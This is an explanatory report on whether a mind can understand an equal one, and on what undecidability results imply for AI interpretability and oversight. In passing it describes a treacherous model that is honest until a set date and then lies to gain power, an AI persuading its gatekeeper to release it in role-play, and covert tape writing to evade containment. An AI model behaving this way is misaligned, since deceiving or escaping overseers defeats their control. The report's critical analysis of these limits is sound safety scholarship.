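# Can one mind fully understand another of equal capacity? The formal limits and what they imply for interpreting and overseeing AI

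## The claim that no mind can understand its equal

Many writers on the brain have held that a mind can fully understand only what is simpler than itself, which would mean that people can never fully understand the human brain. The claim now also matters for artificial intelligence. Researchers in *interpretability* try to explain a neural network's behaviour from its internal workings, and researchers in *scalable oversight* look for ways to let a weaker supervisor, often with help from AI, judge the work of a stronger system. If no mind can understand its equal, both kinds of work reach a limit once the machine is as capable as whoever is checking it. In this report, the *examiner* is the person, program or AI system doing the checking, the *subject* is the mind or system under study, and a *peer* is a subject with the same capacity as its examiner.

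The best-known version is a quip attributed to the physicist Emerson M. Pugh, that if our brains were simple enough for us to understand, "we would be so simple that we couldn't." O'Toole (2016), in *Modern Adage*, traced the line in print to 1977, when Pugh's son George Edgin Pugh used it to open a chapter of *The Biological Origin of Human Values*. A footnote there dates the remark to "around 1938", so the date depends on the son's account. O'Toole also found two publications from 1980 that credit the biologist Lyall Watson. Quotewise's *If the human brain were so simple that we could understand it* credits a different Emerson Pugh, an IBM engineer born in 1929, who would have been a child in 1938.

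The quip depends on using "simple" to describe the brain both as a thing to study and as an instrument for studying things. Pugh assumed that a brain that was simple in one sense would also be simple in the other. An economist had meanwhile tried to prove a similar claim.

### Hayek's argument from classification

Friedrich Hayek first made his case in 1943. According to Lewis's *Ontology and the History of Economic Thought*, he was arguing against behaviourists and physicalists who wanted the study of human action to leave out beliefs and purposes and refer only to physical objects. Hayek gave a fuller version in *The Sensory Order* (1952), where he argued that to explain something is to build a model of it in the brain, and that building a model is a kind of classifying.

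Hayek distinguished an "explanation of the principle" from an explanation of the detail. Most people who can explain a clock know how a mechanism can turn its hands at a constant speed, but they could not predict, before a particular clock is built, how fast it will run or where its hands will be at a given moment. More work can usually supply the detail. Practical obstacles sometimes prevent this, as with the shape of a particular ocean wave, but Hayek thought that the brain faces an absolute limit in explaining itself. He wrote that any classifying apparatus "must possess a structure of a higher degree of complexity" than the things it sorts. A brain could therefore explain the principle of how it works, or of how any equally complex object works, but never the detail.

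In his proof, Hayek measures an object's complexity by the number of headings under which the apparatus files it. If there are *n* headings, and an object may or may not fall under each, there are 2ⁿ possible kinds of object, so ten headings give 1,024 kinds. An apparatus that responds differently to each kind needs 2ⁿ different responses, and Hayek takes this much larger number as the complexity of the apparatus. One of his examples is a machine that sorts objects by length, which must be able to respond to many lengths even though each object has only one.

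Hayek's argument is flawed because he counts attributes when he measures the object but combinations of attributes when he measures the apparatus. Ten on-off switches have 1,024 possible settings, so a device with ten switches can register any object defined by ten yes-or-no attributes. Counted in attributes, the device and the object are equal, with ten each. The argument shows only that a device must have at least as many possible states as there are kinds of thing for it to tell apart. That requirement allows the device and the object to be equal, which is the case Hayek wanted to exclude.

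Hayek also conceded more than people who repeat the idea usually do. He accepted that a brain of a higher order might explain ours, though not itself. He also thought that people who knew only the principle on which the brain works might build a machine that completely reproduced the brain's action and predicted what the brain would do. He saw no contradiction in this, just as there is none in designing a calculating machine whose results the designers cannot foresee. The limit therefore applies to a brain working without such a machine.

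Hayek had a separate objection to self-explanation, which he called a "logical contradiction". A complete account of how the mind pictures the world would have to include a picture of that picturing, then a picture of that one, without end. But a mind modelling another mind doesn't have to model its own model, unless the other mind is modelling it in return. The regress therefore supports Hayek's thesis about a brain's knowledge of itself, but not about its knowledge of its equals. *Hayek and the Machines* (Caton, 2025) connects Hayek's view with Kurt Gödel's work on undecidability and Alan Turing's on whether a program will ever finish running. The ideas are similar, but Hayek's argument from counting classes doesn't use either proof.

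### The informal argument in steps

The idea is still current among neuroscientists. In Nautilus' *Neuroscience's Existential Crisis* (2021), Grigori Guitchounts suggests to Jeff Lichtman, who maps the wiring of brains at Harvard, that human brains may not be equipped to understand themselves. Lichtman replies that there may be something fundamental in the thought "that no machine can have an output more sophisticated than itself". Neither man offers a proof. Set out in full, the reasoning behind remarks like these seems to be:

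1. To understand a thing fully is to hold a full model of it.
2. A full model is at least as large as the thing it models.
3. A mind needs some of its room for other work, including the work of consulting its models, so any model inside it is smaller than the mind itself.
4. A peer is as large as its examiner.
5. Therefore no examiner can hold a full model of a peer, and so none can fully understand one.

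The conclusion does follow. Each of the first three premises is open to doubt, though, and for different reasons.

Guitchounts's own work challenges the idea that understanding requires a full model. His recordings from the visual areas of rat brains came to 13 trillion numbers, which would fill 116 billion printed pages. He explained what they meant in fewer than two dozen pages. His account left out a great deal, which made him uneasy, but readers can learn something about rat vision from it that they would not learn from reading the raw numbers.

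A Jorge Luis Borges story, retold by Guitchounts, illustrates the claim that a full model must be as large as its object. In the story, an empire's cartographers make a map the size of the empire. A full map of a landscape with no repetition may have to be that large. But an engineer can describe a memory chip with a million identical cells by specifying one cell, how the cells connect, and how many there are. How far descriptions of minds can be shortened in this way is a question for mathematics and measurement. The third premise assumes that the model has to be inside the examiner's head, but people can also keep models outside their heads, as they usually do with maps.

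### Four things "understanding" can mean

Much of the disagreement comes from the verb. A cheap pocket calculator that handles eight digits is enough to separate four senses of it.

A *complete description* is an exact specification of the subject. An engineer has one for the calculator if they have its circuit diagram, down to the last gate, and the contents of its memory at the moment it switches on. The description is complete even if the engineer has never read it.

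*Exact prediction* means saying correctly, in advance, what the subject will do on every input. A child with a second calculator of the same model can do this without a diagram by pressing the same keys first. The engineer could also do it by tracing signals from gate to gate with a pencil, but a single long division might take all afternoon.

To reach a *general verdict* is to establish that a stated property holds of the subject on all inputs. For a calculator, one such property is that multiplying two numbers gives the same display in either order. There are about ten thousand trillion pairs of eight-digit entries, and a test rig that tried a million pairs a second would need more than three hundred years to check them all. The engineer might settle the matter in a morning, without multiplying any particular numbers, by proving from the diagram that the circuit always forms the true product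 and then cuts it to eight digits. Computer scientists call such a property *semantic* because it concerns what a program does, not how its text is written. Rice's theorem, a 1953 result about verdicts on semantic properties, applies to methods meant to work for every possible program, not to a proof about one calculator.

Most owners have none of these. They have a *working explanation*, a shorter account that answers most of their questions, with some error. "It does ordinary arithmetic to eight digits and shows an error if the result is too big" is enough for nearly everyone. It fails in some cases, though. On many cheap calculators, dividing 1 by 3 and multiplying the answer by 3 gives 0.9999999. Hayek's "explanation of the principle" is a working explanation in this sense. David Deutsch drew part of the same distinction while discussing free will with John Horgan in *The Infinite Optimism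 of Physicist David Deutsch*: "Explanation is not the same as prediction".

These differences matter because people often cite a proof against one sense of understanding as if it ruled out the others. The five-step argument, if it worked, would show that a mind cannot hold a complete description of its peer. The mind might still be able to give a working explanation of the peer, or establish that the peer lacks a particular dangerous behaviour. For someone overseeing an AI system, ruling out such a behaviour may be more useful than predicting every sentence the system will produce.

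### Three things "capacity" can mean

"Equal" also needs defining. Capacity may mean *memory*, the amount an examiner can store at once, or *computing time*, the number of steps the examiner can take before an answer is due. It may also mean *strength of reasoning*, which to logicians is the range of general statements a reasoner can prove from the principles it accepts.

Capacity can mean memory, speed, or the range of statements a system can express, and two systems can be equal in one respect and unequal in another. A calculator with a sixteen-digit display has more memory than an eight-digit model, and one with a faster chip performs more steps per second. Neither can prove that *a* + *b* equals *b* + *a* for all whole numbers, because neither can express a statement about all whole numbers. A student with a pencil is much slower than both but can follow the proof. Two copies of the same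 AI model can also be unequal if one has a second to answer and the other has an hour.

Hayek's count of possible responses and the "room" in the five-step argument are both closest to memory. Neither covers an examiner who has no more memory than the subject but much more time, and who works through an external description piece by piece.

### Programs, machines and networks

Most attempts to replace such arguments with proofs come from the theory of computing. An *algorithm* is a procedure for answering every question of a certain kind, exact enough that a machine could follow it; long division is an example. A *program* is an algorithm in a form a computer can run. To reason about all programs at once, Turing described an imaginary device in 1936, the *Turing machine*, which reads and writes symbols one at a time on an endless tape according to a finite table of rules. He showed that one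 such machine, the universal machine, can imitate any other if its tape carries a copy of the other's rules. Nielsen recounts in *Interesting problems* that Turing and his supervisor Alonzo Church did this work with pencil and paper before modern computers existed.

The universal machine counts against Pugh's quip because it shows that a simple machine need not be weak. Its table of rules can fit on a page, so it is simple to study, yet with enough tape and time it can carry out any computation that any computer can.

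The endless tape is an idealisation, since calculators, data centres and brains all have finite memories. Theorists model a machine with a small fixed memory as a *finite automaton*, which Caton, following a standard textbook, defines as a list of states, an input alphabet, rules for moving between states, a starting state and a set of accepting states. An examiner with enough time can, in principle, settle any question about such a machine's behaviour by working through all its states. Some famous impossibility proofs need the endless tape, so we have to check case by case whether they also apply to a finite subject.

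A *neural network* is a program made of a long chain of simple mathematical functions, loosely modelled on neurons. At each stage, the network multiplies the incoming numbers by other numbers, called *weights*, adds up the results, applies a simple rule and passes the outcome on. Programmers write the short code that does this, but an automatic training process sets the weights, adjusting them a little at a time until the outputs are good. Large language models have many billions of weights.

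Anyone who has the weights and the code therefore has a complete and exact description of the network. Brain scientists have nothing close to this for a brain. According to Nautilus, a wiring diagram of one mouse brain would take up two exabytes, over twenty thousand times the estimated size of all the books ever written, and would still leave out the electrical activity. For an AI system, an examiner in practice needs only a hard disk to have the complete description that is impossible according to the informal argument, though having it does not explain why the network answers as it does.

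Proofs about computing also differ in whether they concern the hardest possible input (the *worst case*) or the inputs that usually turn up (the *typical case*). For example, the travelling salesman problem asks for the shortest route through a list of cities. On the hardest maps, the time that known exact methods need grows explosively with the number of cities, yet good software routinely finds the best route through thousands of real ones. Similarly, even if a proof shows that no examiner can always succeed, an examiner that nearly always succeeds may still be possible.

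### Closed minds and universal explainers

This debate often draws on two philosophical positions, one pessimistic and one optimistic. Colin McGinn holds the pessimistic one. In *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* (1989), he calls a type of mind *cognitively closed* to a property or theory if its ways of forming concepts cannot extend to grasping it. Monkeys may be able to grasp a theory that rats cannot, but they presumably cannot grasp what an electron is. McGinn thinks it would be odd if evolution had left humans with no such gaps, and he argues that we are cognitively closed to whatever property of the brain gives rise to consciousness.

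McGinn argues by elimination. Introspection acquaints people with their conscious states but not with the way those states depend on the brain. Observing the brain reveals things laid out in space, and he holds that no spatial property could make the dependence intelligible. The remaining option is inference, which is how physicists discovered molecules and other things they could not see. He claims that explaining physical data only ever requires physical concepts, so theorists who start from such data will never arrive at the property that explains the dependence. This last step looks vulnerable, because a theorist can look for whatever explains the match between brain recordings and people's reports of their experience, and those data are not purely physical.

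McGinn calls the centuries of failure "suggestive, but scarcely conclusive", so his argument rests mainly on his account of how people form concepts. He challenges readers to imagine any perceptible property of the brain that would dispel the mystery. Someone who found one, or reached the explanation another way, would have refuted him.

McGinn's argument does not depend on whether two minds are equal in capacity. He says in a footnote that a large increase in general intelligence would not help us solve the mind-body problem. Descendants with far bigger frontal lobes would be just as unable to solve it if they still formed their concepts from perception and introspection. By the same reasoning, a mind no bigger than ours, but built to form concepts differently, might find the problem easy. He leaves open whether such a mind is possible.

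Deutsch is optimistic about what people can understand. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), in passages reproduced in the online discussion *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI*, he replies to the astrophysicist Martin Rees, who had suggested that parts of reality may be beyond us as quantum theory is beyond chimpanzees. Deutsch argues that if we lack only speed or memory, we can make up for it with computers, as we long have with pencil and paper. If we lack something that no added equipment could provide, then the claim amounts to saying that the world is not explicable, which Deutsch regards as an appeal to the supernatural. He thinks people are "universal explainers", able to understand anything that can be explained. He guesses that a true artificial intelligence would be one too, and so would not differ in kind from us.

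McGinn would answer that a theory can be closed to a particular kind of mind without being supernatural. Deutsch responds to that point in *David Deutsch*, a podcast interview with Patel. Suppose grasping some idea requires a special piece of brain. That piece affects the rest of the brain through electrical signals and chemicals, so an artificial device that computed the right ones could have the same effect, and a person who lacked the piece could grasp the idea once fitted with the device. Deutsch does accept limits of time, because some travelling salesman problems would take longer to solve than the universe will last.

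Patel challenged Deutsch with evidence of differences between people. More than a fifth of American adults score at the lowest level of a national literacy survey, where totalling a bank deposit slip is too hard, and identical twins raised apart have IQ scores that correlate at about 0.8. Deutsch replied that, brain damage aside, differences in literacy reflect what people have learned and wanted to learn, and that the twin correlation could come from something unmeasured in how the children were treated. His reply about the twins is weak, because an unmeasured cause could explain almost any correlation. But the figures are not evidence against his main claim, which is about what people could understand with additions and enough time.

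It is hard to say what would refute the idea that people can understand any explanation. The obvious counterexample would be an explanation that another intelligence has and that no suitably equipped human could follow. But as one participant in the online discussion pointed out, people cannot think of the thing they cannot think of. They can only notice that they are confused. Deutsch has been more definite about machines. According to The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story*, he would be convinced that an AI had general intelligence if it solved quantum gravity and could explain why it chose that problem and how it found the answer.

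McGinn and Deutsch disagree partly because McGinn asks what a human mind can grasp with the concept-forming powers it has, while Deutsch asks what it could grasp after any amount of extension. Another participant in the discussion granted that a version of himself with enough new hardware, properly joined to his brain, might come to understand anything, but he doubted that this future self could explain it to his present one. He compared this to telling his kindergarten self what group theory means for semiconductor physics. The child could have learned to carry out every step, but would have had no idea why he was doing any of it.

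## What undecidability proofs show about examining programs

Since 2021, several papers have argued that Rice's theorem makes it impossible to guarantee the safety of a sufficiently advanced AI system. The theorem concerns methods that must give a verdict on every program. Henry Gordon Rice built on Turing's 1936 proof about the narrower question of whether a program will ever finish.

### The halting problem

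It is easy to tell that a program that adds two numbers will stop, and that one that counts upwards until it reaches the last whole number never will. It is harder to tell whether a program will stop if it goes through the even numbers from 4 upwards, looking for the first one that is not the sum of two primes. That program stops only if Goldbach's conjecture, a 1742 claim about prime numbers, is false. Running it may not settle the question, because a program that is still going after a year could stop the next day.

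The *halting problem* is to work out, from the text of any program and the input it will receive, whether the program will stop. Turing proved that no program can do this in every case. Suppose that someone had written one, called H. Given any program and input, H always finishes, and it correctly outputs either "halts" or "runs forever". A programmer could then use H as a component of another program, D, which works like this:

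1. D receives the text of some program.
2. D uses H to find out whether that program would halt if it received its own text as input.
3. If H outputs "halts", D goes into an endless loop. If H outputs "runs forever", D stops.

A program can take its own text as input. A word-counting program, for example, can count the words in its own code. Suppose, then, that D receives its own text. If H outputs "halts", D loops forever, so H is wrong. If H outputs "runs forever", D stops, so H is also wrong. Since H was supposed to be right every time, no such program can exist.

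This is a *diagonal argument*, which builds a case that does the opposite of whatever a supposed universal predictor predicts about it. Computer scientists call the halting problem *undecidable*, meaning that no single algorithm can correctly answer, for every program and input, whether the program halts. The term applies to the whole class of questions, not to any one of them. For a particular program and input, either the algorithm that always outputs "halts" or the one that always outputs "runs forever" gives the right answer, and the difficulty is knowing which one does.

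### From halting to other behaviour

Rice extended the result to nearly everything people want to know about what programs do. Suppose a checker, C, could tell for every program whether it has the property "never outputs the word 'yes'". C could then be used to solve the halting problem. To find out whether a program P halts on an input x, a programmer would write a program, W, that ignores its own input and runs P on x, discarding anything P prints. W prints "yes" if P finishes and prints nothing otherwise, so C's answer about W would settle whether P halts on x.

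W outputs "yes" if P halts on x, and outputs nothing if P runs forever. C's answer about W therefore shows whether P halts. C examines only W's text, so nobody has to run W, which might take forever. This works for every P and every x, so C would solve the halting problem. Turing proved that no program can do that, so C cannot exist.

The same argument works for every *non-trivial* semantic property, meaning one that some programs have and others lack. For any such property, we can choose a program G so that exactly one of G and a program that loops silently forever has the property. Suppose W runs P on x and, if P halts, behaves exactly like G. If P never halts, W loops silently forever. Whether W has the property therefore depends on whether P halts, so a checker for the property would solve the halting problem. Every non-trivial semantic property is therefore undecidable, a result known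 as Rice's theorem.

If a program outputs "yes" on some input, an examiner can eventually confirm this by trying more and more inputs for longer and longer. But no general method can confirm that a program never outputs "yes" on any input. This is a problem for oversight, which usually aims to confirm that some bad behaviour never occurs.

### From programs to AI systems

In *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (2021), Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues replace "outputs 'yes'" with "harms humans". They describe a program that runs an arbitrary Turing machine and, if that machine halts, harms people. A perfect harm detector would therefore solve the halting problem. To apply this to a superintelligence, they assume that it can simulate any Turing machine and that its inputs include everything a Turing machine could run. They conclude that no algorithm can always block the superintelligence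 when it would do harm and let it act otherwise.

The Max Planck Society, which was behind part of the work, announced it in *We wouldn't be able to control superintelligent machines*. In the announcement, Iyad Rahwan, who co-wrote the paper, explains that an onlooker would not know whether the containment algorithm was still analysing the threat or had stopped to contain the AI. The paper is milder than the headline because it allows for approximate methods whose error rate can be made as small as one likes, though never zero. Many overseers would gladly accept that.

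The assumption about simulation is also too weak to support the argument. Consider an interpreter, a program that runs any other program it receives, whose last stage deletes the word "yes" from whatever it is about to print. This interpreter can simulate every Turing machine, yet it plainly never outputs "yes". So it can be easy to establish what a program will never output, even if it can run any other program. Nobody knows how to write a comparable last stage for harm, but that is because nobody can define harm exactly, which is a different problem from the one Rice studied.

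*Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), makes the related point that engineers could build an AI so that it does not run arbitrary subroutines. Its main objection is that the theorem concerns arbitrary programs, while people who build AI care about particular ones. Similarly, mathematicians can prove Pythagoras's theorem even though no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement. CSER concedes that real AI systems may still be very hard to predict because they are so complex.

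Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, doubts that Rice's theorem applies to the relevant traits. The theorem covers only traits that two programs must share if they give the same outputs for the same inputs. Such programs can differ in speed, and Fox suggests that intelligence depends partly on speed, since nobody would call a chatbot intelligent if it took a year to answer each query. They can also differ in containment, as Fox defines it, because one program might write a secret on the machine's tape and erase it before giving an innocent output, and anyone watching the tape would have learned the secret.

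Fox is right that these traits fall outside Rice's theorem, but this changes little for containment. For any program P and input x, a programmer can write a second program that runs P on x, using an encoding in which the secret cannot appear by accident, and prints the secret if P halts. The second program is contained if and only if P never halts on x, so a perfect containment checker would still solve the halting problem. Fox accepts that some traits outside the theorem are undecidable and suspects that containment is one of them. Fox's evidence is weaker than this reduction because it concerns human gatekeepers rather than algorithms. It comes from role-playing games in which a person playing the AI persuaded the gatekeeper to release it in three cases out of five.

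A similar recent paper, *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution*, combines the halting problem with Gödel's incompleteness theorems and concludes that any sufficiently expressive AI system will show some undecidable behaviour. CSER's objection applies here too, because showing that some questions about a system are undecidable does not show that the questions its overseers care about are undecidable.

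### What people can settle one machine at a time

Alfonseca and colleagues used *busy beavers* to illustrate how hard containment would be. A busy beaver is a Turing machine that holds a record, such as running for the most steps, among machines with the same number of states that start on a blank tape and eventually halt. Proving that a machine holds the record requires determining, for every machine of that size, whether it halts. When Alfonseca and colleagues wrote, this was still unknown for about 40 five-state machines. Allen Brady, who solved the four-state case, predicted in 1990 that nobody would ever prove the five-state answer.

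*Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) reports an online collaboration's proof that, of the five-state Turing machines that halt, the longest-running takes 47,176,870 steps. There are nearly 17 trillion five-state machines, but most differ only in the names of their states or in instructions they never reach, which left 181,385,789 to settle. The collaborators wrote a series of *deciders*, programs that each determine whether the machines in one large family halt and give no answer for the rest. The deciders could not settle thirteen machines, so people had to write a separate proof for each. One of the thirteen falls into a repeating pattern only after more than 5 × 10⁵¹ steps. Coq, a program that checks every step of a formal proof, has verified the whole result.

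Rice's and Turing's theorems rule out a universal method, but the collaborators did not need one, because they could keep inventing new methods until they had settled every machine. Success was not guaranteed, and Blanchard and colleagues call it lucky that no five-state machine turned out to encode a famously hard problem.

Their work also counts against part of CSER's reply, which says that writing a program whose outcome is unpredictable in principle takes deliberate effort. Nobody designed Antihydra, a six-state machine that researchers found while searching for long-running ones. It halts only if, at some point in a simple sequence of numbers, the odd terms outnumber the even ones by more than two to one. By a rough estimate, the chance of that is less than one in 10 to the power of 224 million, but Blanchard and colleagues had no proof that it never happens and expected one to be extremely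 hard to find. Someone may yet prove it, so Antihydra may not be unpredictable in principle, but it shows that a tiny program can be very hard to examine even if nobody intended it to be. Training sets a neural network's weights, and nobody chooses them for clarity, so CSER's comparison with engineers who write transparent code fits ordinary software better than neural networks.

### Finite machines

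Turing's proof and Rice's both need subjects that can use unlimited memory and time. A subject with *m* bits of memory and a fixed input has at most 2ᵐ possible states, so if it is still running after 2ᵐ steps, it must have returned to an earlier state and will loop forever. An examiner can therefore determine whether it halts by running a copy and counting the steps. The copy needs *m* bits and the counter about *m* more, so roughly twice the subject's memory is enough. But the run could take up to 2ᵐ steps, which for only 300 bits is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

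In *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) use Rice's theorem to show that *inner alignment* is undecidable for arbitrary models. Inner alignment is whether a model really pursues an objective that its designers have specified perfectly. Because of this result, they recommend building only models that always halt. They published a longer version as *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (2025).

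A standard neural network does a fixed amount of computation for each input. If inputs are *L* bits long, an examiner could in principle run all 2ᴸ of them and judge every output. Melo and colleagues also describe a method that takes much less computation. It judges each output as it appears and replaces any bad one with a harmless default, much as the interpreter above deletes "yes". An *agent*, a system that calls a model repeatedly until a task is done, might never stop, so they would add a counter that forces it to.

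The claim that guaranteed halting makes other properties decidable is too strong. Take a program that receives a whole number *n*, runs P on x for *n* steps, and prints "yes" if P has finished by then and "no" if it has not. This program halts on every input. But it prints "yes" for some *n* exactly when P halts on x, so deciding whether programs of this kind ever print "yes" would require solving the halting problem, which is impossible. The question becomes decidable only when the inputs also have a maximum length. Language models have such a limit because they can read only a limited amount of text at a time.

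Melo and colleagues also say that checking one finite computer takes a much larger one, which would itself take an even larger one to check. This is one of the few claims in these papers that depend on the relative capacity of examiner and subject. The step-counting method shows that the extra memory can be modest, though the time required grows enormously. Their claim also concerns checking case by case, and a proof can be far shorter, like the engineer's proof that a calculator's circuit multiplies correctly. How much computation it takes to establish facts about finite networks is a question for complexity theory, not undecidability.

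### Trakhtenbrot's theorem and systems that rewrite themselves

In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) argues that considering only finite machines does not make verification possible. He relies on a theorem that Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950 about first-order logic, the standard formal language for claims about "all" and "some" objects. Trakhtenbrot showed that no algorithm can determine, for every statement in this language, whether it is true in all finite structures, where a structure is a collection of objects and the relations between them.

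The proof represents a computation as a grid, with a row for each step and a column for each cell of the tape. For any Turing machine, a logician can write a statement that the first row is the machine's starting position, each later row follows from the previous one by the machine's rules, and the machine halts in some row. Some finite grid satisfies this statement exactly when the machine halts. The statement's negation is therefore true in all finite structures exactly when the machine never halts, so an algorithm that recognised such truths would solve the halting problem.

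Gumbau Mezquita grants that an exhaustive search can settle any question about one fixed finite system, but he rules out a method for certifying safety across all possible finite hardware configurations. Those configurations have no maximum size, even though restricting the question to finite machines was supposed to impose a limit. A company that runs a model on particular hardware needs a verdict for that hardware, or at most for all configurations up to some size.

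His answer is that an AI able to rewrite itself might turn into any configuration. He represents self-modification as a fixed rule that converts each program into its successor. He uses Rice's theorem to prove that, under certain conditions, no algorithm can tell for every starting program whether the rule will leave its safety status unchanged. He concludes that an algorithm can certify lasting safety only for a system whose behaviour has stopped changing.

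This conclusion does not follow, as a small example shows. In the example, a program is safe if it answers every question and never answers "yes". The rule for self-modification adds 2 to every even answer, turns every odd answer into "yes", and leaves "yes" as it is. This rule meets Gumbau Mezquita's conditions, because it would make a safe program that always answers 1 unsafe and would not make a program that never answers safe. If the starting program answers 2 to everything, its successors will answer 4, then 6, then 8. The behaviour never stops changing, but a one-line proof shows that "yes" never appears. His theorem rules out a method that works for every starting program, but a designer can still choose a starting program and a rule for which safety can be proved.

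A designer could also let the system adopt a new version only if a proof of safety comes with it. Gumbau Mezquita discusses this arrangement and its drawbacks. The system has to wait while a checker examines each proof, and it has to forgo safe changes whose proofs are too long.

### Whether the examiner's capacity matters

Neither Turing's proof nor Rice's depends on the relative size of the examiner and the subject. H could run on a phone or on a computer the size of a galaxy. D is slightly larger than H because it contains H, but the theorem is still not a limit specifically on understanding equals, since enlarging H also enlarges D.

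An examiner can also fail on a subject far simpler than itself. Mathematicians usually work from a set of axioms called Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory, or ZF. As Blanchard and colleagues recount, researchers have built a 748-state Turing machine that lists proofs from these axioms and halts if it finds a contradiction. If ZF is consistent, the machine runs forever. But Gödel showed that a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency, so nobody who reasons only from ZF can prove that the machine never halts. This is true even though the machine has only about 1,500 short instructions and a mathematician's brain is vastly more complex. Extra memory or time would not help, because the relevant capacity here is strength of reasoning.

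Size does matter in that a small examiner cannot be right about every machine in a sufficiently large class. The halting answers for all machines with, say, six states form a finite list, so some program could in principle contain them all. But Alfonseca and colleagues point out that, by the original busy beaver proof, the program needed for machines with *n* states must grow more complex without limit as *n* grows. However, an overseer examining a single peer does not need to be right about every machine of the peer's size.

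Gumbau Mezquita tries to connect the theorem with supervision. He argues that a weak supervisor will miss some violations, while one strong enough to catch them all must itself be a general AI, which needs its own supervisor, and so on without end. He counts a system as strong if it is *Turing-complete*, meaning that it could run any program if it had enough memory. Even very simple systems meet this standard, including Turing's universal machine, which fits on one page. Being Turing-complete makes a supervisor neither as capable as its subject nor impossible to verify. His argument also overlooks simple proof-checking programs, which do not have to reproduce everything their subjects can do.

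### What tests cannot rule out

The philosopher Marcus Arvan reaches a similar conclusion without using Rice's theorem. In *AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals*, an opinion piece in Scientific American based on his paper in *AI & Society*, he compares two rules that a language model might have learned. One is to tell humans the truth. The other is to tell them the truth until the model gains power over humanity at a set future date, and then to lie. Every test before that date gives the same result under both rules. He argues that there will always be endless rules of the second kind, so no amount of testing can show that a model is aligned.

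Arvan is right that a finite set of observed outputs cannot logically exclude every bad rule. Gumbau Mezquita proves formally that for any method based only on a program's behaviour on a finite set of inputs, some program behaves well on those inputs and badly elsewhere. This is an instance of the problem of induction, which affects anything we test, however simple. A pocket calculator could be made to give wrong answers from 2030 onwards, and no test today would reveal it.

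However, someone who opened the calculator and found no clock could rule that out. Arvan extends his argument to research on the inner workings of models, arguing that it too examines only a tiny share of the situations a model could meet. This is fair when researchers watch a network's internal activity on a sample of inputs, but wrong about proofs from the weights and code, which can cover all inputs at once. His own remedy is to manage AI as societies manage people, through policing and incentives. Those methods assume that what deterred someone in the past will continue to deter them. If finite evidence can never support a conclusion about future behaviour, it cannot support that assumption either.

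### How engineers verify particular programs

A method for checking programs is *sound* if it never approves a bad program and *complete* if it approves every good one. Rice's theorem shows that, for any non-trivial semantic property, no method can be sound, complete and certain to finish on every program. Engineers usually give up completeness and accept "don't know" as a possible result.

One common technique replaces the exact set of situations a program can reach with a larger set that is easier to describe. If the larger set contains nothing bad, the program never does anything bad. If it does contain something bad, the analysis is inconclusive, because the program might never get there. Most of the busy-beaver deciders work this way, looking for a set of configurations that includes the machine's starting configuration, that no step of the machine leads out of, and in which the machine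 never halts.

Another approach is to restrict the language in which people write programs. Many languages have a *type system*, a set of rules about which operations apply to which kinds of data, and the computer will not run a program that breaks the rules. This excludes some harmless programs, such as one that adds a number to a word in a line it never reaches, but every program that passes is free of that kind of error. If a language allowed programs to print only digits, no program in it could output "yes". Programmers could still carry out any computation in that language, and the halting problem for its programs would still be undecidable.

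The most demanding approach is to write a program together with a proof that it does what it should. A computer can check such a proof step by step. For most of the field's history, this approach took so much expert labour that few projects attempted it. A standard example is the seL4 *kernel*, the innermost part of an operating system, which took 20 person-years to verify. CSER cites the verification of an operating system as one of the field's successes and as evidence that people can reason reliably about particular programs.

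Rice's theorem applies to methods that must judge any program they are given, so it is consistent with the verification of seL4, which required a proof for only one particular kernel. That success does not guarantee that anyone will succeed with the next program. But engineers can also change a program until they are able to judge it. When an attempted proof exposes a bug, for example, they can repair the code and prove the new version correct.

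Alfonseca and colleagues dismissed formal verification because it worked only for highly restricted programs, such as those for scheduling trains. The verification of the seL4 kernel weakens that objection for ordinary software, because a kernel has to serve whatever programs run on it. It weakens the objection less for AI systems, because a proof can establish only what someone has stated exactly, and nobody has defined what it means for a system to harm people as exactly as programmers can define a memory error.

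## Whether a full description of a mind fits inside an equal mind

The five-step argument against understanding a peer depends on the claims that a full model takes up as much room as the thing it models and that a mind has no room to spare. A questioner on the website AskPhilosophers suspected that a mind trying to take in its own workings would fail in the same way that an old PC running Windows 2000 fails to run software designed for Windows 8, perhaps for lack of free space. One version of this argument is correct and can be proved by counting alone.

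### The version that works

Suppose the examiner and the subject are computers of the same make, each with *N* bits of memory. Since the hardware is identical, a complete description of the subject only has to specify the contents of its memory, which can be any of 2ᴺ strings of ones and zeros. If the examiner needs *w* bits for its own program and working, it has *N* − *w* bits left for the description. Those bits have only 2ᴺ⁻ʷ possible settings, so the examiner can distinguish at most one in 2ʷ of the possible subjects. Even if *w* is only 20 bits, less than three characters of text, that is fewer than one in a million.

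No encoding can guarantee that a machine will have room for a peer's full description and still have room to work. But the proof shows only that some possible peers won't fit, so a particular peer may still fit.

A similar count shows how rare short descriptions are. Shortening an *N*-bit string by more than *k* bits means replacing it with a string of at most *N* − *k* − 1 bits. Counting the empty string, there are 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2ᴺ⁻ᵏ⁻¹ = 2ᴺ⁻ᵏ − 1 of these shorter strings. Each can stand for only one original, so fewer than one in 2ᵏ of the 2ᴺ originals can be shortened that much.

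With *k* = 10, that is fewer than one in 1,024. With any compression program, more than 99.9 per cent of all possible million-bit files will shrink by ten bits at most. Everyday files shrink much more because they are unusual strings, full of repeated words or patches of the same colour. Whether a mind fits inside its equal therefore depends on whether minds are unusual in this way.

### Kolmogorov complexity and Chaitin's theorem

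The *Kolmogorov complexity* of a string is the length of the shortest program that outputs it. A string of a million ones has very low complexity, because a one-line program can print it. A string of a million coin tosses almost certainly has a complexity of about a million bits, because the counting proof applies to programs too. Changing the programming language changes the complexity by at most a fixed amount, because a translator between two languages has the same length whatever the string. *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (2025) explains that theorists like this measure because no other computable way of measuring description length can give a result that is shorter by more than a constant.

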